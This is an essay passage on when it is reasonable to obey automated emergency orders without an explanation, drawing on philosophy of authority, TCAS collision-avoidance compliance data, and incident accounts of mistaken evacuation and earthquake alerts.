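In two minutes, the duty officer can check several of the things the forecasting model depends on, if the city has put them on one screen and he has practised. He can't find out in that time whether the model itself is sound. The times below are guesses that a drill could correct.

| Check | Time | What would change the order |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the alarming gauge with the ones beside it | 15 seconds | Only one gauge is high, or its reading jumped in a single step |
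| Look at the maintenance log | 15 seconds | Someone is working on that gauge now |
| Look at the camera below the dam | 20 seconds | Muddy water is coming through, which confirms the alarm |
| Look at the cameras on the north road | 20 seconds | The road is blocked or under water |
| Compare the list of recipients with the flood map | 20 seconds | The order is going to people whose streets will stay dry |
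| Telephone the engineer at the dam | 30 seconds | She can see the cause of the reading |

The first two checks could justify stopping the order, especially together. A camera image of a dry dam should count for less, because water pressure can rise inside a dam before anything shows outside. The road and the recipients matter even when the alarm is true. If there is a problem with either, the officer should correct the order instead of stopping it, for example by limiting it to the flood zone.

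The engineer may not answer the phone, so the city has to decide beforehand whether the order goes out if the officer is still unsure when the two minutes end. If the order is going only to the flood zone, it should go out, because a needless evacuation harms those residents much less than a missed flood.

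## When it is reasonable to obey without an explanation

Once the duty officer issues the order, residents must decide whether to obey it, with no gauges to compare and no engineer to telephone. Many of them will have to obey without being given a reason or act too late. Obeying without an explanation is often reasonable, as when airline passengers brace because a flight attendant shouts at them to. Philosophers have offered two arguments that help settle when it is reasonable, one about whose orders a person should follow and the other about which computer results she should believe.

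### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting her will to somebody else's. He answers that an authority must help people do what they already have reason to do, a view he calls the service conception. Its central claim, the normal justification thesis, is that an authority is legitimate for someone who would do better at acting on her own reasons by following its directives than by judging alone.

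Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out two further conditions. The independence condition limits authority to matters where getting the answer right is more important than deciding for oneself. The knowability condition requires that people be able to find out whether the other two conditions hold. For the dam, the argument would run:

1. A resident has her own reasons to escape a flood and to avoid a needless evacuation.
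2. She would act better on those reasons by following the system's orders than by judging alone.
3. In a flood, getting the answer right matters more than deciding for herself.
4. She can know that the second and third premises are true.
5. If all this holds, the order is legitimate and takes the place of her own weighing of the matter.
6. So she should leave by the north road, although nobody has told her why.

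None of the premises involves an explanation. In Placani's example, the board of a yacht club bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who knows that the board manages the marina better than she could has reason to obey, even if she can't tell from the rule what is good about obeying it. The fifth premise also means that she shouldn't weigh the ban together with considerations the board has already taken into account. According to *The Service Conception*, Raz excludes only reasons against obeying, so a resident told to evacuate who sees brown water in the street may count it as one more reason to leave.

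On Raz's account, an authority imposes a duty by expressing an intention to impose it. Software probably has no such intention, so it makes more sense to treat the city as the authority and the dam system as its tool.

The second premise is true of only some residents. In the earlier calculation, a resident below the railway line did better by leaving at every alarm, while one whose street would stay dry did better by staying. So the order has authority over the first resident but not the second. Raz accepts that authority can vary from person to person. But the dam message doesn't give a location, so neither resident can tell which one she is.

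That makes the fourth premise the weakest. Raz himself writes that without trustworthy beliefs about the conditions, a person's belief in an authority is "haphazard". Placani doubts that people can meet his standard even in calmer settings, for three reasons:

- Showing that someone would do better by obeying shows only that she should act as if the authority were legitimate, not that it is.
- She may have no way to compare the value of a better outcome with the value of deciding for herself.
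- It may be unclear what would count as acting better on her reasons at all.

The first of these has little force in the dam case, because a resident with ten minutes needs a reason to act and does not yet need a theory of legitimacy. The second rarely arises in a flood, though it would for a man who wants to stay with a dying parent. The third applies to anyone who has to weigh a small risk to her life against a certain loss of wages. Placani also uses Ulrike Heuer's point that a false belief can explain or excuse an action without justifying it. On this view, a resident who has good grounds to think the system reliable, and follows an instruction that leads her into the water, is excused for obeying but not justified.

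Other critics reject the thesis itself. *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, by Star and Delmas, describes an attack by Stephen Darwall, who bases authority on relationships in which people can make demands of each other and hold each other to account. On his view, a system that is good at choosing roads is worth following but has no right to command. This hardly matters to a resident who only wants to know whether to leave, but it would matter a great deal if the city wanted to fine people for staying. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the thesis is an inadequate test for democratic governments. A council that accepted this would have to defend the dam system by showing who had authorised it to give orders, as well as by its results.

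### Believing a result nobody can explain

Raz's second premise needs evidence that the system is good at its job. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that such evidence doesn't have to come from looking inside. They write about medical AI, and their position, computational reliabilism, applies to the dam as follows:

1. A person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time.
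2. Evidence can show that a process is reliable without anyone following its internal steps.
3. Such evidence exists for the dam system.
4. So the duty officer is justified in believing its forecast, although nobody can explain it.

Durán and Jongsma take four kinds of evidence from earlier work on computer simulations. The first is verification and validation, which compares the program's output with known solutions and with measurements. Engineers at the dam could do this with gauge records from other dams. The second is robustness analysis, which tests whether a result survives small changes to the model. The third is a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and the fourth is expert judgement. They would accept information about a model's inner workings as a further indicator, but not a sufficient one.

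One argument against relying on explanations is that they can require trust too. If a second program explains what the first one did, the user has to trust the second program, which may be just as hard to inspect and may have left out something important. This argument is strong against attribution scores and other explanations that developers add afterwards, but much weaker against a short decision tree, which people can read without a second program.

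Durán and Jongsma argue that even all four kinds of evidence together can justify believing an algorithm's output but don't settle what to do about it. In their example, an algorithm correctly reports that a premature baby has an increased risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once and others would wait for symptoms, and both groups could say they were putting safety first. Likewise, deciding who should leave requires a premise about costs, such as the cost-loss rule, as well as a reliable flood forecast.

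Critics have challenged both parts of this position. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of the arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, and they discuss the difference between justifying a belief and justifying an action. In their reply, *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma say that one worry their critics share concerns the merits of reliabilism as an alternative to transparency.

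The third premise is the main difficulty in emergencies. Durán and Jongsma themselves point out that the reliability of Watson for Oncology, a cancer treatment program, differed between a hospital in New York and one in Copenhagen. A dam model that worked well on concrete dams in a dry country might do badly on an earth dam after a wet winter, and nobody would learn this from its average score.

### What thirty good orders prove

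Suppose the dam system has issued 30 evacuation orders and every one of them chose a safe road. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of 30 successes in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the record can't rule out at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

After 30 orders without a failure, the upper limit on the system's failure rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3 divided by the number of orders, or 10%. The system may be much better than that, but the record is weak evidence that it is, because a system that fails one time in ten would still complete 30 orders without a failure about 4% of the time. To show at the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the city would need about 300 orders without a failure, or about 473 with one. At one order a year, 300 orders would take three centuries.

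Both figures assume that the next crisis resembles the past ones and that the orders are independent. Thirty orders during one storm would be closer to one test than to 30. If both roads stayed dry on all 30 occasions, choosing by coin toss would have produced the same perfect record.

The table shows how much depends on this. Its last column assumes that 1 in 5 crises is of a new kind and, pessimistically, that the system fails in all of them.

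| Orders without failure | Highest likely failure rate if the next crisis resembles the record | Highest likely failure rate if 1 crisis in 5 is of a new kind |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 22.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20.1% |

A longer record barely improves the last column after the first hundred orders. Engineers would learn more by simulating strange cases, such as a landslide and a flood on the same night. Simulations are limited by what the engineers can imagine and by their model of the valley, but they can include floods that no one has lived through.

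### Advisers and commanders

Even an excellent record may not justify complete deference. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that people should treat experts as advisers, whose word is evidence, rather than as authorities, whose word replaces all of their own reasons. Someone who has given up all her own reasons has no way to notice when a trusted expert tells her something outrageous. Lackey is writing about belief, but the same problem arises for a driver who reaches the north road and finds it under water.

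Suppose the system chooses a safe road 99% of the time, so the odds that the road is safe are 99 to 1. The driver then sees deep water across it, which happens on 1 in 1,000 safe roads and half of unsafe ones. The odds fall to 99 × 0.001 ÷ 0.5, or about 0.2 to 1. That is a 17% chance that the road is safe, so she should turn round. If she had only heard a rumour that the road was unsafe, and such rumours were twice as common for unsafe roads as for safe ones, the road would still be about 98% likely to be safe, and she should keep going.

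Treating the system as an adviser therefore leads to almost the same behaviour as obeying it, except when a person has strong evidence of her own. Raz leaves some room for this exception. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he distinguishes clear mistakes from great ones. If someone adds up thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, anyone can see that the sum is wrong without redoing it. Raz allows that an authority's orders might not bind when they are clearly wrong in this way. An order to take a flooded road is a clear mistake, while a poor choice of route might be a greater mistake that nobody in a car could detect.

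A practical weakness of the adviser view is that people overrate their own evidence. A driver who has used the south bridge for twenty years may feel as certain as the driver who can see water. The best-documented orders without reasons are those that pilots receive in the last seconds before a possible collision, and they come with a rule against such second-guessing.

### "Climb, climb"

TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, is the standard anti-collision equipment on airliners. About once a second, it queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how long it will be until each comes closest. If another aircraft might pass dangerously near, the crew first get a traffic advisory, which prompts them to look for it. Between 15 and 35 seconds before the closest point, depending on altitude, they get a resolution advisory, which is an instruction such as "climb",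 given without a reason.

TCAS chooses the direction by calculating what would happen if the pilot climbed and if the pilot descended. It assumes that the pilot takes five seconds to react and then accelerates at a quarter of the force of gravity until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. Suppose an aircraft is flying level and another will pass 200 feet below it in 25 seconds. By then, the manoeuvre would change its height by about 460 feet. Climbing would leave the two aircraft about 660 feet apart, whereas descending would take the first through the other's altitude and leave them only about 260 feet apart. TCAS therefore chooses "climb", and then picks the gentlest version that gives enough room. If both aircraft have TCAS, they exchange messages so that one goes up and the other down.

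IATA's *Assessment of pilot response to TCAS RA guidance material* calls an immediate and correct response to an advisory "essential". It tells pilots to follow the advisory even when a controller has told them otherwise, a rule that became clear only after a disaster.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people, many of them children, and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the advisory was to climb, but the controller repeated his instruction and the crew kept descending. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft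 were descending when they collided, killing all 71 people.

The danger of conflicting instructions from controllers and TCAS was already known. In a bulletin dated the same month, EUROCONTROL (2002), the European air traffic organisation, described an earlier incident involving an ATR 72 and a Boeing 737 at 7,000 feet in cloud. A busy controller told the 737 to descend when the two aircraft were head on and less than five nautical miles apart. A few seconds later, TCAS instructed the ATR to descend too, and its pilot obeyed. The 737's own TCAS advisory was the opposite of the controller's instruction. In January 2001, a similar conflict over Japan had injured about 100 people on an airliner that narrowly missed another.

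German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual gave the controller's instructions priority over TCAS, which it treated as an additional aid. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization clarified that pilots must follow TCAS advisories. Engineers later improved the software's ability to reverse an advisory when one aircraft isn't complying.

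At Überlingen, both crews obeyed an order they couldn't check. The aircraft would probably have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS or if both had ignored it, but they had no agreed rule for which to follow when TCAS and the controller conflicted. The same problem would arise at the dam if a police officer waved traffic south while alerts on every phone in the city directed it north. The city therefore needs to decide in advance which instruction takes priority, and tell both the police and the public.

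### How often pilots obey

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, used radar data from nine million flight hours over the busiest part of Europe to assess 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. Using a strict method that judged compliance only by whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed, they found that pilots had followed 37.9% of the advisories after eight seconds and 55.1% of those still in force after twelve.

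Their second method allows for reaction time and for how fast an aircraft can change its vertical speed. The table gives the results after eight seconds for the 894 advisories they assessed this way.

| Advisory | Number | Followed | Too weak a response | No response | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 30% | 41% | 24% | 3% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 34% | 35% | 23% | 4% | 4% |
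| Level off | 624 | 65% | 28% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| All | 894 | 55% | 31% | 9% | 1% | 4% |

Most pilots did roughly as instructed, but nearly a quarter of those told to climb or descend had not reacted. Pilots in level flight did worst. Of the 38 told to climb or descend, 2 had followed the instruction properly and 24 had not responded at all.

In *What's going on up there?*, Drozdowski and Michalski (2020) used the strict method and reported that pilots flew 34% of advisories in the opposite direction. Many of these pilots were probably just slow to respond. An aircraft climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when told to level off may still be climbing eight seconds later, and the strict method counts that as an opposite response. By the second method, 1% of responses were truly opposite.

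Obeying an advisory seems to help. In close encounters, the 5 pilots who followed a "descend" advisory passed an average of 393 feet above or below the other aircraft, compared with 250 feet for the 9 who did not respond. For "climb" advisories, the averages were 625 and 297 feet, but only 2 pilots followed the advisory. These samples are too small to prove much.

Nobody knows exactly why so many trained professionals fail to comply. Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate the reasons. Earlier estimates of non-compliance had ranged from 1% to 35%, so a voluntary survey collected 3,800 responses from pilots in 90 countries, according to SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey*. One possible reason is that pilots look out of the window, see an aircraft at a safe distance and decide that the advisory is unnecessary. According to FlightGlobal, the international pilots' association warns that the aircraft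 they see may not be the one on the display.

Lack of practice may also contribute. Drozdowski and Michalski counted one advisory for every 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flew 800 hours a year would get one about once every eight years outside a simulator.

Pilots followed "level off" advisories about twice as often as "climb" or "descend". This is evidence against another possible reason for ignoring TCAS, that needless alarms had taught pilots to distrust it. About two-thirds of advisories are instructions to level off, and TCAS often issues these when controllers have already arranged a safe gap and the aircraft are merely approaching it fast. If needless alarms were the reason, pilots should have ignored these advisories most. They may have followed them more often because they were about to level off anyway.

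Airbus has responded partly by asking less of pilots. One function reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace, and another helps the crew follow an advisory using the autopilot and flight director. Crews can also wrongly assume that their equipment is working. Michalski and Drozdowski studied two weeks of airline flights and found that 0.6% were flown with TCAS in a mode that can't issue resolution advisories. Most of those crews had probably selected it by mistake. TCAS could not have told them to climb, so the lack of an instruction didn't mean they were safe. Another 1.4% of flights had no working TCAS.

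### From rules to a table

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, replaces its rules with a computed table. Engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and elsewhere developed it for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They first describe an encounter by a few quantities, such as the difference in altitude, the two vertical speeds, the time left and the advisory already in force. They then assign costs to outcomes, with a very large one for a near collision and small ones for alerting the crew or changing the instruction. A computer works backwards from the moment of closest approach and calculates the expected cost of each advisory in each situation:

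Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the present situation, a is an advisory, and c is its immediate cost. P is the probability that the situation becomes s′ a moment later, and the last term assumes that the system will choose the lowest-cost advisory from then on. In flight, ACAS X estimates the current situation, looks it up and issues the advisory with the lowest cost.

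Suppose a near collision costs 10,000 and an alert costs 1. If the chance of a near collision is 1 in 5,000 without an alert and 1 in 50,000 with one, the expected cost is 2 without the alert and 1.2 with it, so the system alerts the crew. This resembles the cost-loss rule, but the calculation also covers how the encounter could unfold.

An engineer can trace a TCAS advisory through the system's rules, although there are so many that this is laborious. ACAS X advises a pilot to climb rather than descend because the number for climbing was lower. That explanation is completely accurate but almost useless to the pilot. Only the people who review the penalties and probabilities before the system is installed can judge it.

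They can also test the table. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues worked out mathematical conditions for a safe advisory and found situations where a version of ACAS X conflicted with them. Engineers working on a version for drones compressed a table of about two gigabytes into neural networks of a few megabytes, and in 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues developed a method that could prove some properties of those networks. Engineers can therefore check an opaque system more strictly than many human experts are checked, provided that they can describe its task in a handful of quantities, but evacuating a city involves many more.

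### What pilots have and residents don't

It is reasonable for the pilot to obey because of the arrangements surrounding the order, whether or not she understands the software. Most of those arrangements are missing at the dam.

| | Pilot told to climb | Resident told to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Knows what the danger is | Yes, another aircraft | No |
| Knows where the order came from | Yes, an instrument in the cockpit | No |
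| Has practised | In a simulator | Probably never |
| Cost if the order was needless | Usually a few hundred feet of altitude | An evening, a day's wages or a dangerous journey |
| Other people's orders fit with hers | Yes, if the other aircraft has TCAS | Only if the road can carry everyone |
| Knows which order wins in a conflict | Yes, since 2003 | Only if the city has decided |
| Past cases to judge by | Thousands of advisories | Perhaps no real dam failure |

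The city could supply several of these without explaining the model. It could name the sender, hold a drill, publish a map of the flood zone and decide who can overrule whom. (Naming a responsible specialist made little difference in the imagined fire described earlier, where nearly everyone was already willing to go.) A published map would do the most to support Raz's fourth premise, because residents could find out years ahead whether obeying an order to leave would serve their own reasons. The city can't supply the record of past cases or make leaving home as easy as a short climb.

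A resident who knows she lives in the flood zone can reasonably obey an unexplained order from a source she recognises, even if the system is right only half the time. The case for obeying is much weaker for a resident who has never seen a flood map. She has good reason to spend a few minutes finding out more, unless she can see that the danger is close.

### Seconds before the shaking

Earthquake early warning leaves no time for an explanation. An earthquake sends out fast waves, which travel at roughly 6 km per second and usually do little damage, and slower waves, which travel at about 3.5 km per second and cause most of the strong shaking. Sensors near the source detect the fast waves. Software then estimates the earthquake's location and size, predicts the shaking and sends alerts that travel far faster than either type of wave.

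Suppose detection takes three seconds, and processing and delivery take another five. By then the damaging waves have travelled 28 km, and everyone within that distance feels them before the alert arrives. Someone 70 km away gets about 12 seconds of warning. At a normal reading speed of four words per second, a thirty-word explanation would use up more than half of that time.

Waiting for more data would make the alert more accurate but shorten the warning. A large earthquake may also take many seconds to grow, so the first estimate can be too low. Sarah Minson and colleagues showed in 2018 that people who want alerts only for strong shaking will often get little or no notice. To get useful notice, they have to accept alerts for weaker expected shaking, most of which will be harmless.

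It is reasonable to obey an earthquake alert without an explanation because getting under a table takes so little effort. If doing so prevents harm 200 times as great as the inconvenience, it is worth doing whenever the chance of dangerous shaking is above 0.5%. People could therefore accept nearly 200 needless alerts for each useful one. It would be absurd to accept that many needless orders to evacuate a city, because evacuation is far more disruptive.

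These alerts also include some explanation. American phone alerts from ShakeAlert, the system that covers the West Coast, state that an earthquake has been detected, tell people to drop, cover and hold on, and name the source. They leave out the earthquake's size and location, which would hardly change what anyone should do in 12 seconds. The rest of the explanation has to come beforehand, through school drills and public information. This preparation doesn't guarantee that people will act. When Kazuya Nakayachi and colleagues surveyed people in Japan who had received such alerts in 2018, most thought the alerts useful, but few had taken protective action. Many had stayed where they were or only prepared themselves mentally.

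### Whether false alarms wear out obedience

People might eventually ignore a system that issues so many needless alerts. The best-known evidence for this "cry wolf" effect comes from American tornadoes. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the share of recent warnings in each area that were false alarms. When that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher.

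Those effects are large, and they concern deaths rather than intentions. But Simmons and Sutter didn't observe what anyone did on hearing a warning. They controlled for many differences between places and storms, but tornadoes may also be harder to see coming or to survive in areas where they are hard to forecast.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) isolated the effect of false alarms in an experiment, though only in a game about salting roads, like the one in their earlier work. They varied how often the advice to salt was unnecessary. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions. With very low rates, this was presumably because advice that avoids nearly all false alarms also misses some frosts. Lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference to compliance or to the quality of decisions, but adding the probability of freezing improved both.

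Later surveys give conflicting evidence on whether false tornado alarms make people less likely to protect themselves. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. But residents' estimates of the false alarm rate were unrelated to the real rate, so it is hard to see how experience of false alarms could have caused the difference. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found no link between a county's real false alarm rate and protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to take shelter. Both studies rely on people's reports of their own behaviour, which are a weaker measure than casualties.

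The evidence suggests that false alarms do some harm, but that people tolerate many of them when the hazard is familiar and sheltering is easy. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings in this period were false, yet many people still took cover. Evacuating is much harder than sheltering, so people probably tolerate fewer false dam alarms, but none of these studies measured this.

A resident can also reasonably keep obeying a system after losing trust in it. Suppose she starts out thinking that either half of the dam alarms are true or only 1% are, and that the two possibilities are equally likely. After three false alarms in a row, the chance that she has the more accurate system falls from 50% to about 11%, and the chance that the next alarm is true falls from about 25% to 6.6%. If she lives below the railway line, where leaving is worthwhile when the chance of a true alarm is above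 0.5%, she should still go. The city can help her by announcing before the first alarm that about half of them will be false. Otherwise, she may take the first needless evacuation as proof that the system doesn't work.

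## What is owed after the event

Suppose the city evacuates, the dam holds and everyone comes home the next day. An explanation of the order can still help engineers repair the system, the city or a court decide who was responsible, and residents decide whether to obey the next order. Little of this was possible during the crisis, when nobody knew whether the order was right.

An explanation could affect the next evacuation, as the earlier figures show. The resident who didn't know whether she had the accurate system or the poor one put the chance that the next alarm would be true at about 25%, and one false alarm lowers that to about 17%. Suppose she lives in the flood zone and is on oxygen, so leaving would do her 40 units of harm, against 200 if the flood caught her. She should leave only if the chance that the alarm is true is above 20%, so after one false alarm she should stay at home.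 Suppose the city then shows that a faulty gauge caused the false alarm and that it has replaced the gauge. If good and bad systems were equally likely to have such a gauge, the false alarm isn't evidence about which kind she has. Her estimate goes back to about 25%, and she should leave next time.

This works only if she believes the city, which has an obvious interest in describing the fault as small and already fixed.

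### A right to an explanation

In Kafka's *The Trial*, officials arrest and eventually execute Josef K. without telling him the charge or the court's rules. Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, thinks the story is horrifying partly because K. lacks what she calls informed self-advocacy. This is the ability to have a say in an institution's rules, plan around them, and hold officials to account for mistakes.

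Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanations because they need them for informed self-advocacy. She treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. The limit must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, and do so better than the alternatives, without imposing too great a burden. She thinks the interest in informed self-advocacy is weighty enough in hierarchical institutions that people can't avoid. A city's warning system is arguably such an institution, since residents can't choose a different one and its mistakes could kill them.

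Vredenburgh argues that people need an explanation as well as evidence of a mistake, though evidence alone is easier to provide. One example is Kyle Behm, a job applicant who learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on an employer's personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants would not have known what to make of the score unless someone explained why the employer thought the test relevant. A resident with a file of gauge readings would have much the same trouble interpreting them without an explanation.

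A full account of every decision would be expensive to produce and hard to follow, and a simple one might leave out what matters. Vredenburgh therefore argues that decision-makers owe people the general rules and the reasons for them, along with free expert help in using this information, but usually not the causal history of a particular decision. In her example, an Australian government algorithm looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly across the year, which produced false debts for people with seasonal work. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could contest their debts without learning how the algorithm had handled their own case.

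For the dam, the rule might be to order an evacuation when the forecast chance of failure passes 40%, and to choose whichever road the flood map shows as dry. Residents who knew the rule could object that 40% is too high or that the map is out of date, but they could not tell from it that a gauge was broken. The Australian mistake was in the rule, whereas a gauge can fail one afternoon even if the rule is sensible. Vredenburgh partly allows for this, because she thinks evidence of unfairness can trigger a duty to explain more. A needless evacuation of 500,000 people could reasonably trigger one too.

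Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases people have no such right. They think an explanation is usually superfluous, impossible to obtain, or a worse way to get what people want from it than some alternative. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right. They also object to demanding more justification for automated decisions than for similar policies made in other ways.

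Their objection is strong against a right that each resident would exercise separately, because residents mostly want a system that works, and an inspector with access to the records would do more for that than half a million letters. The objection is weaker against a duty to publish one account for everybody, which would cost far less and which residents need to decide how to respond to the next alarm.

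Cordasco and Véliz argue that an explanation is useful for self-advocacy only if it is true and people can check it independently. In open-ended decisions, where nobody can list the criteria in advance, they argue that these demands conflict with accuracy, so a general right to detailed explanations would make decisions worse. They think organisations may still owe such explanations for reasons of legality, fairness and trust. At the dam, this is a good argument against replacing an accurate flood forecast with a cruder one that people can read. It doesn't apply to keeping records, because saving a gauge reading doesn't make the forecast less accurate.

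### What an investigator needs

An investigator has to find out what happened on a particular day, so a general rule is only a starting point. The table lists the records she would need from the dam.

| Record | What she could settle with it |
|---|---|
| Sensor inputs, as the system received them | Whether the pressure was high or a gauge was broken |
| Model version | Whether the city had approved this model, and whether a recent update changed the forecast |
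| Thresholds | How high the forecast had to be to trigger an order, and who chose that level |
| Options considered | Whether the system rejected the south road or never looked at it |
| Message sent, with its text, area and time | Whether residents received the order that the system issued |
| Who could have stopped it | Whether the duty officer was at his desk, what his screen showed and how long he had |

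She needs to read the records together to assign responsibility. Suppose the gauge was broken. If a technician had reported it a month earlier, the fault lies mainly with whoever ignored the report. If nobody could have known, she would ask why the designers let a single gauge trigger an evacuation. And if the officer's screen showed the neighbouring gauges at normal levels, she would ask why he let the order go out, though he may have had two minutes and no training.

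The record of options considered is the easiest to leave out, because a system can work without saving the roads it rejected. Without that record, the investigator can't easily tell whether "the south bridge will flood" was the real reason for the decision or one that the software added afterwards.

Running the model again after the event may not reproduce the original result. Suppose the forecast on the day was 41%, just above the threshold for an order. Some readings reached the system an hour late, but the database now includes them as if they had arrived on time. The rerun gives 38% and no order, so an investigator could wrongly conclude that the software had malfunctioned.

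A rerun may also give a different result because the developer may have retrained the model since, or because the road data may come from an outside service that keeps only the latest map. A language model can give different answers to the same input. If two messages arrived a fraction of a second apart, their order may have mattered, and a rerun may reverse it. A network fault may have disappeared. The city therefore has to save the inputs and a copy of the model at the moment of the decision. With those, the investigator can also test whether the bridge affected the decision.

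### An alert to ten million people

On 9 January 2025, Los Angeles County mistakenly sent nearly 10 million people an evacuation warning for the Kenneth Fire. In *Emergency Alert Sent in Error* (2025), published the same day, the county's emergency director made no specific apology and did not say what caused the error, but he named the communities the county had meant to warn: Calabasas, Agoura Hills and West Hills.

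The county gave a fuller account after members of Congress asked for one. In a letter of 1 April, Los Angeles County (2025) wrote that Genasys, which supplies its alert software, had traced the error to one version of the user interface but could not reproduce it. The county knew of nothing on the screen that could have warned its staff. In May, Congressman Robert Garcia's office reported in *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report* (2025) that the outline of the evacuation area had never reached the federal system that passes alerts to phones, that Genasys's software had not warned staff the outline was missing, and that the alert had gone to the whole county.

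Genasys agrees that the operator set up the alert correctly, but denies that its software failed and blames a network disruption. Both explanations can be true, since a network can lose data and software can check that the data arrived before sending anything. Genasys says it added safeguards of this kind within 48 hours, so "software failure" seems a fair description even if the network caused the initial problem.

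The staff did make a different mistake. Garcia's office found that the message was vague and didn't specify the location well enough, so people far from the fire had more trouble realising that it wasn't for them. The county cancelled the alert within 2 minutes and 47 seconds but took another 20 minutes to send a correction.

One early explanation was also wrong. Some phones kept receiving old alerts for days, and the county, in its letter, attributed this to phone infrastructure restarting after power cuts. Garcia's office later reported that the causes were network overload, alerts without unique identifiers, and alerts that stayed active too long.

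No independent party seems to have confirmed the network disruption. Garcia's office suggested that the county's outside reviewers investigate it, but the reviewers' 130-page report did not mention the false alert, according to KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*. One county official told the station that the review covered only two other fires.

### 469 alerts in Turkey

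Google's Android Earthquake Alerts system uses the motion sensors in phones to detect earthquakes. Its strongest alert, "Take Action", sounds a loud alarm even on a silenced phone. When a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck Turkey at 4:17 a.m. on 6 February 2023, about 10 million people were close enough to qualify for that alert, and some could have had up to 35 seconds' notice. The system sent it to 469, according to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*. Another half a million people got a weaker alert that would not have woken them. More than 55,000 people died in that earthquake and a second one later the same day.

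The system had detected the first earthquake but estimated its magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9, when it was actually 7.8. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so a 7.8 earthquake releases at least 20,000 times as much energy as a 4.9. Google told the BBC in 2023 that the system had "performed well". Its researchers corrected that account in July 2025, when they reported "limitations to the detection algorithms" in the journal *Science*.

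After changing the algorithm, the researchers simulated the first earthquake again, and this time the system generated 10 million of the strongest alerts. This is good evidence that the software was at fault, because it suggests that the phones had supplied enough data. It is weaker evidence that the new version will work next time, since the researchers knew how large the earthquake was when they made the changes.

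Other figures that Google published are true but easy to misread. The abstract of the *Science* paper, *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025), counts the magnitude 7.8 earthquake among those the system detected. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025), a post for the general public, reports that the median error of the first magnitude estimate has fallen from 0.50 to 0.25, but a median hardly changes if one estimate in a thousand is wrong by 3. The post also describes how the system performed in three earthquakes, none of them from February 2023.

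Later results are encouraging. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system alerted over 16 million users in Turkey's magnitude 6.2 earthquake of April 2025, with a precision of 99%. But the 2023 failure happened in a far larger earthquake, so Turkish users still can't tell from this how the system would handle another one of that size.

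### An earthquake that never happened

On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert, the American earthquake warning system, sent phones an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. The US Geological Survey (USGS), which operates the system, quickly cancelled the alert and said so publicly. ShakeAlert's operations leader told KQED that it was the system's first "through and through false alert delivery". Officials already knew that at least four measuring stations had reported movement.

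Forty days later, USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) gave preliminary causes. Of the five stations that contributed to the false alert, three produced false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the processing centres, one had a broken seismometer, and one picked up local noise in a town. The software's safeguards against such signals were insufficient.

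This is the most useful of the three explanations for an engineer, because it separates the faults and shows how they combined. It doesn't explain why the communications failed or settle a political dispute over the cause. According to a press report republished by Congressman Kevin Mullin's office, California's governor linked the false alert to federal funding cuts and layoffs, while the Interior Department called the cause "purely technical". A technical fault can still happen because nobody was available to maintain the equipment, but the January account did not mention staffing.

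ShakeAlert's automatic summary of the event also records the system's output but not the reasons for it. It gives the time of the first message to a hundredth of a second and lists the initial, peak and final magnitudes as 5.9. It still lists the event under "Earthquake", with the official location and time marked as not available.

### Comparing the three

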